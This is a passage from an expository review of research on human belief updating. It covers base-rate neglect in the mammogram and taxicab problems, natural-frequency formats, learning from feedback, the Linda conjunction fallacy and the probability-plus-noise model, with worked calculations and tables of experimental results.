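People also seem to be less sensitive to strength when problems are more complicated. When the two decks were not mirror images of each other, β fell from 0.76 to 0.56. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) attributes people's reactions to limits on attention and processing capacity, and to how these limits interact with the setting. In its model, people first simplify the problem by attending to part of it, then process that part imprecisely. Its experiments confirmed many of the patterns found with the cards. The two accounts are therefore hard to separate with card data alone, since in both, imprecise processing makes people insensitive to strength.

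### Inferring a cause and forecasting an outcome

How people respond to the same evidence depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) found in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* that people underreacted to signals when inferring an underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when revising a forecast of a future outcome.

A person's probability estimate and forecast can contradict each other. Suppose that good firms earn $120,000 a month on average and bad firms $80,000, with independent variation from month to month. A strong month makes it 80% likely that a firm is good, so the best forecast for the next month is $112,000. An investor who infers too little from the strong month might put the probability at 65%, which implies a forecast of $106,000. If she then predicts $118,000, she has underreacted in her probability estimate and overreacted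 in her forecast.

Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different shortcuts for the two tasks, forecasting an outcome and estimating a probability. People choose a shortcut partly by how closely the figures they see resemble the figure they have to give. An investor who has just seen a monthly profit can easily use that figure to forecast another month's profit, but the figure doesn't resemble a probability. If this is right, a theory based only on signal strength can't explain both tasks.

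In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) tried to explain both errors with one model. In their experiment, a signal's strength depended on several features, including the size of a surprise in a firm's profits and its persistence, or how much of it carries over to the next month. High persistence makes a surprise more useful for forecasting next month's profit, but less useful for judging whether the firm is good, because this month's profit then mostly reflects last month's.

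In their model, people who don't attend fully to a feature partly replace it with a value they are used to. The effect depends on how the features combine. If the average profits of good and bad firms differ by one standard deviation of the monthly surprises, the strength of the evidence that a firm is good is

S = (1 − ρ)ε + (1 − ρ)²/2,

where ρ is persistence and ε is the surprise, in standard deviations above what a good firm would be expected to earn. Suppose that persistence is 0.9, but an investor ignores it and assumes 0.6. From a starting belief of 50%, a surprise of 0.2 should move her to 51%, and she moves to 54%. A surprise of 2 should move her to 55%, and she moves to 71%. She overreacts to both signals, and by more percentage points to the stronger one.

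Participants who judged whether a firm was good behaved as if they ignored persistence completely and assumed a value of 0.6. Those who made forecasts took some account of it and assumed a value of 0.9. When the researchers drew attention to persistence with extra questions, people responded more to it and less to the size of the surprise, which suggests that they were dividing limited attention between the two. Bastianello and Imas (2026) conclude in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* that neglecting a single feature leads people to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as is commonly found, but that this pattern does not always hold when people neglect several features. The card experiment varied little except the mix of suits, so its curve may not apply to news whose strength depends on several things.

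### Types of updaters

A single curve or pair of weights describes an average, but people differ a great deal. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed experiments in which the economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether showed students a handful of balls drawn from one of two bingo cages. The students knew what each cage contained and how likely the experimenter was to use it. They chose the cage they thought was the more likely source of the balls, without giving probabilities.

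Among 79 students at the University of Wisconsin, about 32% gave the prior and the evidence nearly equal weight and made choices close to the Bayesian ones. Another 44% gave the evidence about 1.8 times as much weight as the prior, and 24% did roughly the reverse. The paper's text swaps the labels of these last two groups, so the descriptions here follow its estimated weights. In an average over all the students, the opposite errors of the two groups would partly cancel, making the students look more Bayesian than most of them were.

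The boundaries between types are less certain than these percentages make them seem. Mu and colleagues used two statistical methods to group 221 students in California. Both methods put about half of the students in a group that leaned towards the evidence, but only one produced a group that leaned towards the prior.

The Wisconsin students made the Bayesian choice 82% of the time, yet their expected rate of correct answers was 96.5% of the best possible rate, because most of their mistakes came when the two cages were almost equally likely. Choices like these also can't reveal underinference, because someone who gives both the prior and the evidence half the correct weight will always pick the same cage as a perfect Bayesian. Halving the log odds never changes their sign.

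Someone who gives evidence too little weight loses out only when the exact probability matters. After eight red chips and four blue, a ticket that pays a dollar if the bag is mostly red is worth 97 cents. Someone who gave the evidence half the correct weight would value the ticket at 84 cents. A typical participant, who answers 75%, would refuse to buy it for 80 cents.

Other differences between people don't appear in the two weights. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) estimated a wider set of biases from how people revised whole distributions of belief. He found all the biases he tested for, and some tended to occur together in the same person. Optimism and pessimism were among the most important, as were mistaken expectations that a streak will end or continue. An optimist who gives good news 1.5 times its proper weight and bad news half its proper weight could have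 an average weight of 1, and would then look like a Bayesian in Grether's regression.

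## Medical tests, taxicabs and base rates

In the experiments with bags of chips, people gave the prior about 0.6 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires, but in written problems about medical tests and eyewitnesses, many people ignore it. Two of these problems have become the standard demonstrations of base-rate neglect because ignoring the base rate changes the answer so much.

### The screening problem and the cab problem

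The screening problem is the question about mammograms, in which 1% of the women have breast cancer and the test detects 80% of the cancers, a figure known as its sensitivity. With the false-positive rate rounded from 9.6% to 10%, Bayes' rule gives

P(cancer | positive) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.107,

or about 7.5%.

The calculation is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined population. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.5%. The counts also show that the percentage is low because women without cancer are far more numerous, so a 10% error rate among them produces about 12 times as many positive tests as the cancers do.

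In the cab problem, a cab has caused an accident in a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Of 100 cabs, this witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. The probability that the cab was blue is therefore 12/29, or about 41%, so it was probably green despite the testimony.

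### What laypeople and clinicians answer

When Kahneman and Tversky used the numbers from the cab problem in 1972, the typical answer was 80%, which is the reliability of the witness. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave the same numbers to 64 students in California, but replaced the cabs with business projects. A computer picked one of 100 projects at random, 15 of which were successes, and a test with 80% accuracy indicated whether the chosen project was a success. The students gave the probability of success after a positive test and after a negative one. The correct answers are 41% and 4%. About 56% of the students answered 80% and 20%, as if successes and failures were equally common, and only 5% gave the correct pair. Another 8% made the opposite mistake and answered 15% whatever the test result.

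Clinicians also find such problems difficult. In a study by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, described in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% of 160 gynecologists correctly inferred the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out that physicians often give the test's sensitivity instead. This error is called the inverse fallacy because it confuses the probability of a positive test given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive test.

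Professional experience with a test doesn't necessarily help people interpret its results. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) cites a study in which none of the midwives correctly worked out how likely Down syndrome was after a positive screening result.

These studies measure whether clinicians can solve a written problem, not how they treat patients. There is also some evidence from diagnosis itself. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which diagnosticians gave too little weight to known disease rates and to patients' medical histories.

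### Counts instead of percentages

In 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed that percentages largely caused the errors. People have always learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, and percentages are a recent invention. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* summarises their hypothesis that the mind is tuned to natural frequencies. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants solved 48% of problems stated in frequencies and 22% of those stated in probabilities.

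Later studies tested medical students (*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*) and managers (*Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*). In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help on average. They published the full meta-analysis in 2017, and Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) give its overall rates in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

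| People tested | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants | 22% | 48% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Average in the 2017 meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| British adults in Sirota and colleagues' first experiment | 3% | 1% |

Natural frequencies usually help a great deal, but about three quarters of people still answer incorrectly, so the format can't fully explain base-rate neglect.

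Researchers also disagree about why natural frequencies help. The counts already include the base rate, so the solver only has to add 8 and 99 and divide 8 by the total. Some psychologists therefore attribute the benefit to the visible structure of groups within groups rather than to a mind that evolved to handle counts.

Normalised frequencies help to separate these ideas. They are also counts, but each group is counted out of the same total, such as 80 of every 100 women with cancer and 10 of every 100 women without it. Someone who divides 80 by the combined 90 gets 89%, which is too high because the counts no longer reflect how rare cancer is. In one of Sirota and colleagues' experiments, 23% of people solved a clearly worded problem in natural frequencies, compared with 4% for normalised frequencies, so whole numbers alone are evidently not enough. An earlier study by Vittorio Girotto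 and Michel Gonzalez found that "chances" also helped if they had the same nested structure, although they weren't frequencies. That result is harder to reconcile with the evolutionary account.

### Why most people still fail

Some people convert the helpful counts back into percentages. Weber and colleagues gave 180 students at a German university two problems each, one in probabilities and one in natural frequencies, and asked them to write down their calculations. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 of the 99,990 others, so 10 of the 200 people with fresh needle marks, or 5%, are addicted.

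When the problem was stated as natural frequencies, or counts, 49% of the students still calculated with probabilities. Only 9% of them answered correctly, compared with 61% of those who used the counts. Weber and colleagues suggest that years of school statistics had trained the students to use probabilities, even though that method is harder.

The students chose their own methods, so those who understood the problem better may have been more likely to use natural frequencies. One piece of evidence against this is that a subgroup with more mathematical training solved 50% of the problems, compared with 21% for the other students, but used natural frequencies about equally often.

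Sirota and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to the wording of the problems. They ran seven experiments with 4,909 British adults, mostly on medical screening. In the first, 100 of every 10,000 people have a form of diabetes. A genetic test is positive for 95 of those 100 and for 4,950 of the other 9,900, so the correct probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is 95 out of 5,045, or 1.9%.

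With the wording used in earlier research, 1% of people solved the problem when it was presented in natural frequencies. At least 70 of the 198 people in this group repeated the base rate of 1%, which means they ignored the test rather than the base rate. Their answer was close to the correct one because the test was so poor. The median error was 1.2 percentage points with natural frequencies and 53 with probabilities, although few people solved the problem in either format. A small median error can therefore come from a mistaken method that happens to give nearly the right answer.

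The researchers then rewrote the problem without changing the counts. They made clear which group each number belonged to and introduced the false positives with the words "In addition to those 95 people", a hint to add the two numbers. This raised the share of correct answers to 11%. In a problem about screening for Down syndrome, similar changes raised it from 1.5% to 28%.

In another experiment, 849 people also did the arithmetic for the Down syndrome problem without the story, and 87% got it right. So most of those who failed the word problem could do the arithmetic but didn't see what to calculate. But numerical skill still matters: Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped the more numerate ones.

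Training can overcome much of this difficulty. After Gigerenzer's team taught the gynecologists to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, the share who answered correctly rose from 21% to 87%. This shows that doctors can learn the method, but not that they will use it with patients years later.

### Giving the false positives a cause

Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a different explanation in 2007. In their account, people reason by building a model of what causes what and fitting the numbers into it. The standard screening problem includes a cause for positive tests in women with cancer, but not for those in healthy women. The false-positive rate therefore has no obvious place in the model, and people misuse or ignore it.

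Krynski and Tenenbaum found that people did better when the problem gave a cause for the false positives. For example, people might read that 30% of women have a benign cyst and that half of those with a cyst test positive, instead of reading that 15% of women without cancer test positive.

Later tests have given mixed results. Sirota and colleagues added a sentence to the diabetes problem explaining that some of the gene changes the test detects are harmless. Only 3.5% of people solved this version, compared with 1.9% for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the added sentence only mentioned the cause of false positives, whereas the cyst version gives how common the cause is and how often it produces a positive test. A brief explanation therefore isn't enough, but building the cause into the statistics may still help.

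The cause of false positives also affects how much people should learn from repeating a test. If false positives are random, two positive tests have a combined likelihood ratio of 8 × 8, or 64, and raise the probability of cancer from 1% to 39%. If cysts cause them, a woman with a cyst will probably test positive again, so the second result adds much less. Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues (2014), in *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty*, found that people's estimates were more stable over repeated observations when the false positives had a causal explanation, and that people treated false positives without an apparent cause as random. This supports the idea that people reason about causes, whether or not doing so helps them calculate the answer.

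### Doubts about the correct answer

In 1996, the legal scholar Jonathan Koehler argued in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* that psychologists had exaggerated how much people neglect base rates. He wrote that people rarely ignore base rates completely, and that how much they use them depends on the task. He also pointed out that real base rates are often ambiguous or unreliable, so there may be no single correct answer to compare people's answers with.

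Large samples support his first point. The original lawyers-and-engineers experiment found essentially no effect of the base rate. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated it with more than 2,000 people, using a description of a man called Jack. On average, people put the probability that Jack was an engineer at 52% when engineers made up 30% of the sample he came from, and at 68% when they made up 70%. The odds implied by these averages differ by a factor of about 1.9, whereas Bayes' rule requires a factor of 5.4. On a logarithmic scale, people gave the base rate roughly 40% of its proper weight.

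The cab problem illustrates Koehler's second point. The benchmark of 41% assumes that the witness has the same error rates whatever the mix of cabs. Michael Birnbaum objected in 1983 that a witness who knows that most cabs are green may have taken this into account before saying "blue". Someone who assumes this has no reason to apply the base rate again. Krynski and Tenenbaum wrote a version that removes this possibility. The witness accurately reports the colour the cab appeared to be, but faded paint makes 20% of green cabs look blue and 20% of blue cabs look green. People neglected the base rate less in this version.

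Another objection is that the proportion of blue cabs on the road isn't necessarily the proportion in accidents. Sharp, Fradkin and Eldar (2022), in *Hierarchical inference as a source of human biases*, argue that people sensibly allow for this. One company may hire worse drivers or work on more dangerous roads. If blue cabs are P times as accident-prone as green ones, their share of accidents is

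C = 15P / (15P + 85).

P is unknown, so a careful reasoner has to consider several possible values. This is hierarchical inference, which means estimating one unknown quantity using another at a higher level, in this case a whole company's safety record.

How much this matters depends on how different the companies might be. Suppose that someone considers three possibilities equally likely, that the companies are equally safe, that blue cabs are three times as accident-prone, and that green cabs are. The expected share of accidents involving blue cabs is then 18% instead of 15%, and the probability that this cab was blue rises from 41% to 47%. Larger differences have a larger effect:

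| Possible difference in accident rates | Probability that the cab was blue |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Up to three times, in either direction | 47% |
| Up to nine times, in either direction | 59% |
| One company causes every accident, but nobody knows which | 80% |

So a person can have good reasons to give the base rate less than full weight, but the common answer of 80% requires an absurd assumption about the cab companies.

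Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that people distinguish between the two kinds of base rate. When the problem says that 15% of the cabs *involved in accidents* are blue, the uncertainty about safety disappears, and people use the base rate much more. Birnbaum's theory doesn't predict this difference, since the witness could know either figure. The finding is somewhat uncertain, because the psychologist Steven Sloman failed to reproduce it with one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

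None of these objections can explain the answers about business projects. The computer picked a project at random from a known set, and the test was a machine with a stated error rate, not a witness who could adjust for the base rate. More than half of the students still ignored the base rate completely.

People in other experiments may not believe the stated base rate. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) point out in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* that researchers usually ask for a single number instead of a full distribution of belief. Someone who is certain the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it could be anything from 0.1% to 10% may give the same number, although the second has more reason to revise it.

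### Beyond rare diseases and accurate tests

Like the screening problem, most demonstrations of base-rate neglect combine a very low base rate with a fairly accurate test. These cover only a small part of the range of possible problems, and people might do better on others. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) therefore tested a much wider range of base rates, hit rates and false-alarm rates in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, and analysed each person's answers separately.

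Base-rate neglect appeared throughout this wider range, but not in everyone. One group almost entirely ignored the base rate and another took almost full account of it, so the average weight describes few of the participants.

Bayes' rule best described the answers of the group that used base rates. A linear-additive model, in which people add up the stated numbers after giving each a weight, best described the others. An invented example shows how adding differs from applying Bayes' rule. Suppose that someone answers the screening problem by adding 10% of the base rate to 90% of the test's sensitivity:

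| Prevalence of cancer | Answer by adding | Answer by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 73% | 47% |
| 50% | 77% | 89% |

Someone who combines the base rate with the test information by adding gives answers that are much too high for a rare disease and too low for a common one. The base rate affects these answers only slightly, because adding can't capture how it changes what a positive test means. Stengard and colleagues suggest that base-rate neglect may therefore need a new interpretation.

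They found little evidence that people used simple heuristics, such as repeating the sensitivity, whereas most of the students who judged business projects did just that. But the students had seen only one problem, and people who solve many different ones may work out a more general method. *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning* contrasts theories in which everyone uses the same process with "toolbox" theories, in which people use different rules. The two groups that Stengard and colleagues found count against the single-process theories.

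### Two hundred rounds of feedback

People who face a problem repeatedly and see the outcomes could learn the right answer without calculating it. After the students in Esponda and colleagues' study gave their first answers about the business projects, they repeated the task for another 199 rounds. After each round, they saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded, and the screen kept a record of all earlier rounds.

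A second group of 64 students did the same task without being told the base rate or the accuracy of the test. At first they could only guess, but they could count how often a positive test turned out to be right. After 200 rounds they had seen about 59 positive tests, and their average answer was 46%, close to the correct 41%. The students who had been told the probabilities also had this feedback, but their average answer fell only from 64% to 54%.

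The difference came from the students who had ignored the base rate in the first round. The others ended up with much the same answers as the group that had never seen the probabilities. Further versions of the experiment, all with 200 rounds, showed what had gone wrong:

| Information given besides the outcomes | Average final answer after a positive test |
|---|---|
| The probabilities | 54% |
| The probabilities and a message that the first answer was wrong | 43% |
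| The probabilities and a running summary of the outcomes | 44% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| A running summary of the outcomes | 41% |

Telling students once that their first answer was wrong helped them more than withholding the probabilities did. They could have learned from the outcomes all along but were too confident to do so. Students who knew the probabilities also paid less attention. When Esponda and colleagues let people lock in their answers and stop watching, only half of those who knew the probabilities chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't. The researchers estimate that overconfidence and inattention contributed about equally.

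The researchers found a similar effect in a problem about voting, where people who knew the relevant probabilities again learned less. When they described the options in a more complicated way, people felt less sure of themselves, and knowing the probabilities no longer reduced how much they learned. This suggests that feedback corrects errors people suspect they are making, but is less effective when a wrong answer seems obviously right.

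The students who learned only from outcomes had not become better at Bayesian inference. The record already contained the posterior, so they didn't have to combine a prior with a likelihood. At the end, both groups got a new problem with a different base rate and test accuracy, and this time both knew the numbers. The students who had known the probabilities from the beginning now did better, and many more of the others neglected the base rate. Another experiment, in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023), found only weak evidence that, when the numbers changed, people carried over the simpler rule of raising their estimate after a positive signal and lowering it after a negative one. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Dong, Huang and Yu, 2026) proposes repeating the project experiment with 240 students and adding a version with three possible outcomes.

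Learning from cases also depends on seeing a representative sample. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to diagnose invented patients who had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI system. One version of the system was trained on data with too many dengue cases, so it suggested dengue too often. This version worsened people's base-rate neglect, whereas the version trained on balanced data could reduce it. A doctor at a specialist hospital, where rare diseases are overrepresented, could similarly learn a misleading base rate.

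### A noisy memory of earlier beliefs

Base-rate neglect also affects how people revise their own opinions, when the prior is what they believed a moment ago. Ashinoff and colleagues studied this with a version of the bookbag task, in which participants saw eight beads drawn from a hidden box of mostly green or mostly blue beads. Participants gave an estimate before the first bead and after every draw. The researchers' model applies separate weights to the prior and the evidence after each bead, like those in Grether's regression.

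As with the chips, a low weight on the prior discounts the earlier evidence again at every step. With a weight of 0.88, the first of eight beads ends up with only 0.88⁷, or 41%, of the influence of the last. The bias also limits how certain that person can become. Let w be the weight on the prior and e the amount that each green bead adds to the log odds. After a long run of green beads, the discount on the old belief cancels the new evidence, and the log odds settle at

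e / (1 − w).

In a simulation, Ashinoff and colleagues set w, the weight on the prior, to 0.88 and the weight on the evidence to 0.51. With boxes split 60 to 40, each green bead adds about 0.21 to the log odds, which settle at 1.72, or a probability of 85%, as more green beads are drawn. A Bayesian would reach 96% after eight green beads and continue towards certainty.

To test the model, the researchers showed people the same beads in opposite orders. The final estimates were higher when most of the supporting beads came late. People also revised their beliefs more after a bead that contradicted their current opinion than after one that agreed with it. The model predicts both effects, and both appeared in two online studies.

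Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that people discount the prior because they have only an imprecise sense of what they believed before. Giving less weight to a noisy quantity is sensible. In support of this explanation, people whose answers were more erratic showed more base-rate neglect. It fits tasks where people must remember a belief from one bead to the next better than it fits the screening problem, where the base rate is printed on the page.

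People who neglected earlier evidence more in the beads task also tended to hold more unusual beliefs in everyday life. This suggests that the task measures something that matters outside the laboratory, but the correlation doesn't show that the neglect causes the unusual beliefs.

### How common the evidence is

All of these explanations concern one base rate, the frequency of the disease or of blue cabs. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that Bayes' rule requires a correction for another one, the frequency of the evidence itself. In the screening problem, this is the 10.7% of all women who test positive, which forms the denominator of Bayes' rule. Shavit gives each correction its own weight:

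log judgment = log P(positive | cancer) + a × log P(cancer) − b × log P(positive).

A Bayesian has a = 1 and b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves out that correction, and each combination gives a different quantity:

| a | b | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.075 | Probability of cancer after a positive test |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Sensitivity of the test |
| 1 | 0 | 0.008 | Share of all women who have cancer and test positive |
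| 0 | 1 | 7.5 | How many times more common cancer is among women who test positive than among all women |

The usual wrong answer of 80% therefore leaves out both corrections, not just the one for how rare cancer is.

Research on how people learn which signs predict which outcomes suggests that they neglect the frequency of the evidence. Suppose a doctor has seen 24 patients with a rash, 18 of whom had an infection, and 8 patients with a swelling, 6 of whom had the same infection. For each sign, 75% of the patients had the infection, but the doctor has seen the rash with the infection three times as often as the swelling with it. People tend to judge the more common sign as the better predictor, which is called the cue-density effect. Shavit interprets it as a b below 1, but there are other explanations, such as people giving extra weight to cases where the sign and the outcome occur together.

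Many experiments can't detect this error. If people only choose whether a patient with a rash is more likely to have one disease or another, the frequency of rashes affects both probabilities equally and cancels out. Grether's regression has no term for this frequency either. Shavit proposes an experiment in which people rate how likely an outcome is while the researcher varies how common the sign and the outcome are. If the two weights are separate, varying the frequency of the sign should reveal one weight, and varying the frequency of the outcome should reveal the other. Shavit has not yet tested this prediction.

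## Judging combined events and the Linda problem

Critics could dispute the correct answer to the cab problem, but researchers can avoid that kind of dispute by testing coherence instead, using the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every cold and frosty day is a frosty day, so a day can't be more likely to be cold and frosty than to be frosty. The same rule holds for any two events, related or not. Someone who rates the combination as more likely than one of its parts commits the conjunction fallacy, and a researcher can detect this without knowing the true probabilities.

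### A bank teller and a feminist

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) briefly described a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

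Among students with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. So did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice that one statement included the other, so they tried to make this more and more obvious:

| Version of the question | People | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
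|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for a prize of $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement, after several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Another 58 students read two arguments and picked the more convincing one. The valid argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller, and 65% preferred it.

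Tversky and Kahneman explained these answers by proposing that people asked for a probability instead judge representativeness, which is how well a case matches their mental picture of a category. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit Linda better, but cannot make it more probable. A separate group of 88 students ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each category. Their average rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the average rankings by probability. When the researchers removed the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

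A plausible cause, like a fitting personality, can make a combined event seem more likely than one of its parts. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the combined event was about two different men, one who had had a heart attack and one who was over 55. Professional forecasters made the same kind of error in 1982. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down.

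### Objections to the wording

Participants may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist" because it appeared next to "bank teller and feminist". Several results count against this as a full explanation. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one of the two predictions, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a breakdown without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman also gave doctors lists of a patient's possible symptoms. In direct comparisons, the doctors ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time. Of the 62 doctors who later answered a question about how they had read the lists, 60 said they had not taken a single symptom to mean the patient's only symptom.

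The word "probability" is also ambiguous, since in everyday speech it can mean something like plausibility. One experiment avoided both this word and "and" by having students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can't appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like the die's.

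The wording still affects how many people commit the conjunction fallacy. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) reviewed experiments that used bets or listed "A and not B" as a separate option, and found that between 10% and 50% of people committed it. Asking how many of a group of women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, typically lowers the rate from over 80% to between 20% and 40%.

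Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that asking for counts reduced the error. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of people gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men instead, 25% did. This fell to 11% when people first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counts led people to picture one group inside another. Critics replied that "how probable", unlike "how many", has no clear meaning. Both explanations could be true, but the critics' can't explain why the extra question about age helped, because the wording of the other questions stayed the same.

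Gerd Gigerenzer, who proposed natural frequencies for medical problems, raised a more basic objection, that if probability means long-run frequency, its rules don't apply to a single case such as Linda. Costello tested whether the fallacy also occurs with repeatable events by asking 83 people about Irish weather. Half gave the probability that a random day would be, for example, cloudy, cold, or both cloudy and cold. The other half estimated how many of 100 days would fit each description. The two groups committed the fallacy about equally often, in 49% of cases overall. So the fallacy does occur with repeatable events, and asking for counts doesn't always reduce it.

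### How examples change an estimate

In one comparison, Tversky and Kahneman had separate groups rate the probability of three statements about Linda. The average rating was 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 4.5 for the statement that she is a feminist bank teller. The first two statements describe the same event, so mentioning feminism made it seem more probable.

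Researchers use the term "unpacking" for describing an event by listing examples of it. For example, people give different estimates for the chance that someone is a lawyer and the chance that they are a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer. Listing likely examples tends to raise the estimate, and listing unlikely ones can lower it.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains why the examples in a question can change people's probability estimates. In its model, people count instances they remember or imagine, and the examples affect where they start searching. Suppose a doctor is asked whether a patient's cough comes from an infection. If the question mentions colds and flu, similar infections come to mind easily and the count rises. If it mentions only tuberculosis and whooping cough, the doctor spends effort on rare cases, finds few that fit this patient,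 and gives a lower estimate.

Ease of retrieval can also produce a conjunction fallacy without any personality sketch. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and the median answer was 13.4. They asked other people how many would have "n" as the sixth letter, and the median was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

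### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts proposed that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors when they consult their memories. Suppose that someone remembers 100 days, 10 of them frosty, and misreads one memory in ten. On average, the person misses one of the 10 frosty days and mistakes 9 of the other 90 for frosty ones. The count comes to 9 + 9 = 18, so the estimate is 18% instead of 10%. If p is the true proportion and d is the chance of misreading a memory, the average estimate is

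(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

Random errors produce a systematic bias because, when an event is rare, there are few chances to miss it and many to count it where it didn't occur. With the same d, the average estimate for an event with a 90% probability is 82%, and only estimates for events with a 50% probability are unbiased.

The model explains the conjunction fallacy by the variation around these averages. Almost every frosty day is also cold. If all 10 frosty days were cold, the average estimate is 18% for both "frosty" and "cold and frosty". People consult their memories separately for each question, so either estimate may be higher, and the one for the combination is higher up to half the time. The fallacy should be rarer when the combination is much less probable than either part, which agrees with earlier experiments. The same reasoning explains the disjunction fallacy, in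 which someone rates "cold or frosty" as less probable than one of its parts.

Costello and Watts also worked out how the noise should affect combinations of judgments. By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) always equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Each estimate contains one d from the formula, so subtracting the second pair from the first leaves

(1 − 2d) × 0 + 2d − 2d = 0.

The noise cancels on average, even though all four estimates are biased. It doesn't cancel in a combination such as P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A). This also equals zero under the rules of probability, but the average from people's estimates should be d, because d is added twice and subtracted once.

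In the experiment with 83 people, the first combination averaged 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, although about half the judgments broke the conjunction rule. A second experiment covered more combinations. It had 66 students and nine pairs of weather types, and a perfectly coherent person would score zero on every row:

| Combination of estimates | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
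| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| (A and not B) + (A and B) − A | d | 26.5 |
| (B and not A) + (A and B) − B | d | 26.2 |
| A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | d | 25.4 |
| B + (A and not B) − (A or B) | d | 22.5 |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2d | 48.7 |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + 2 × (A and B) − A − B | 2d | 52.7 |

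The numbers cluster around 0, 25 and 50, as the model predicts with a d of about 0.25. But only three of the combinations are independent and the rest follow from them by algebra, so the table contains fewer tests than it seems to. For example, the combination in the last row is the sum of the two that averaged 26.5 and 26.2, so its average had to be about 52.7 however people made their judgments. At least one reported figure also seems to be wrong, since the 3.8 should equal 26.2 minus 26.5, or −0.3.

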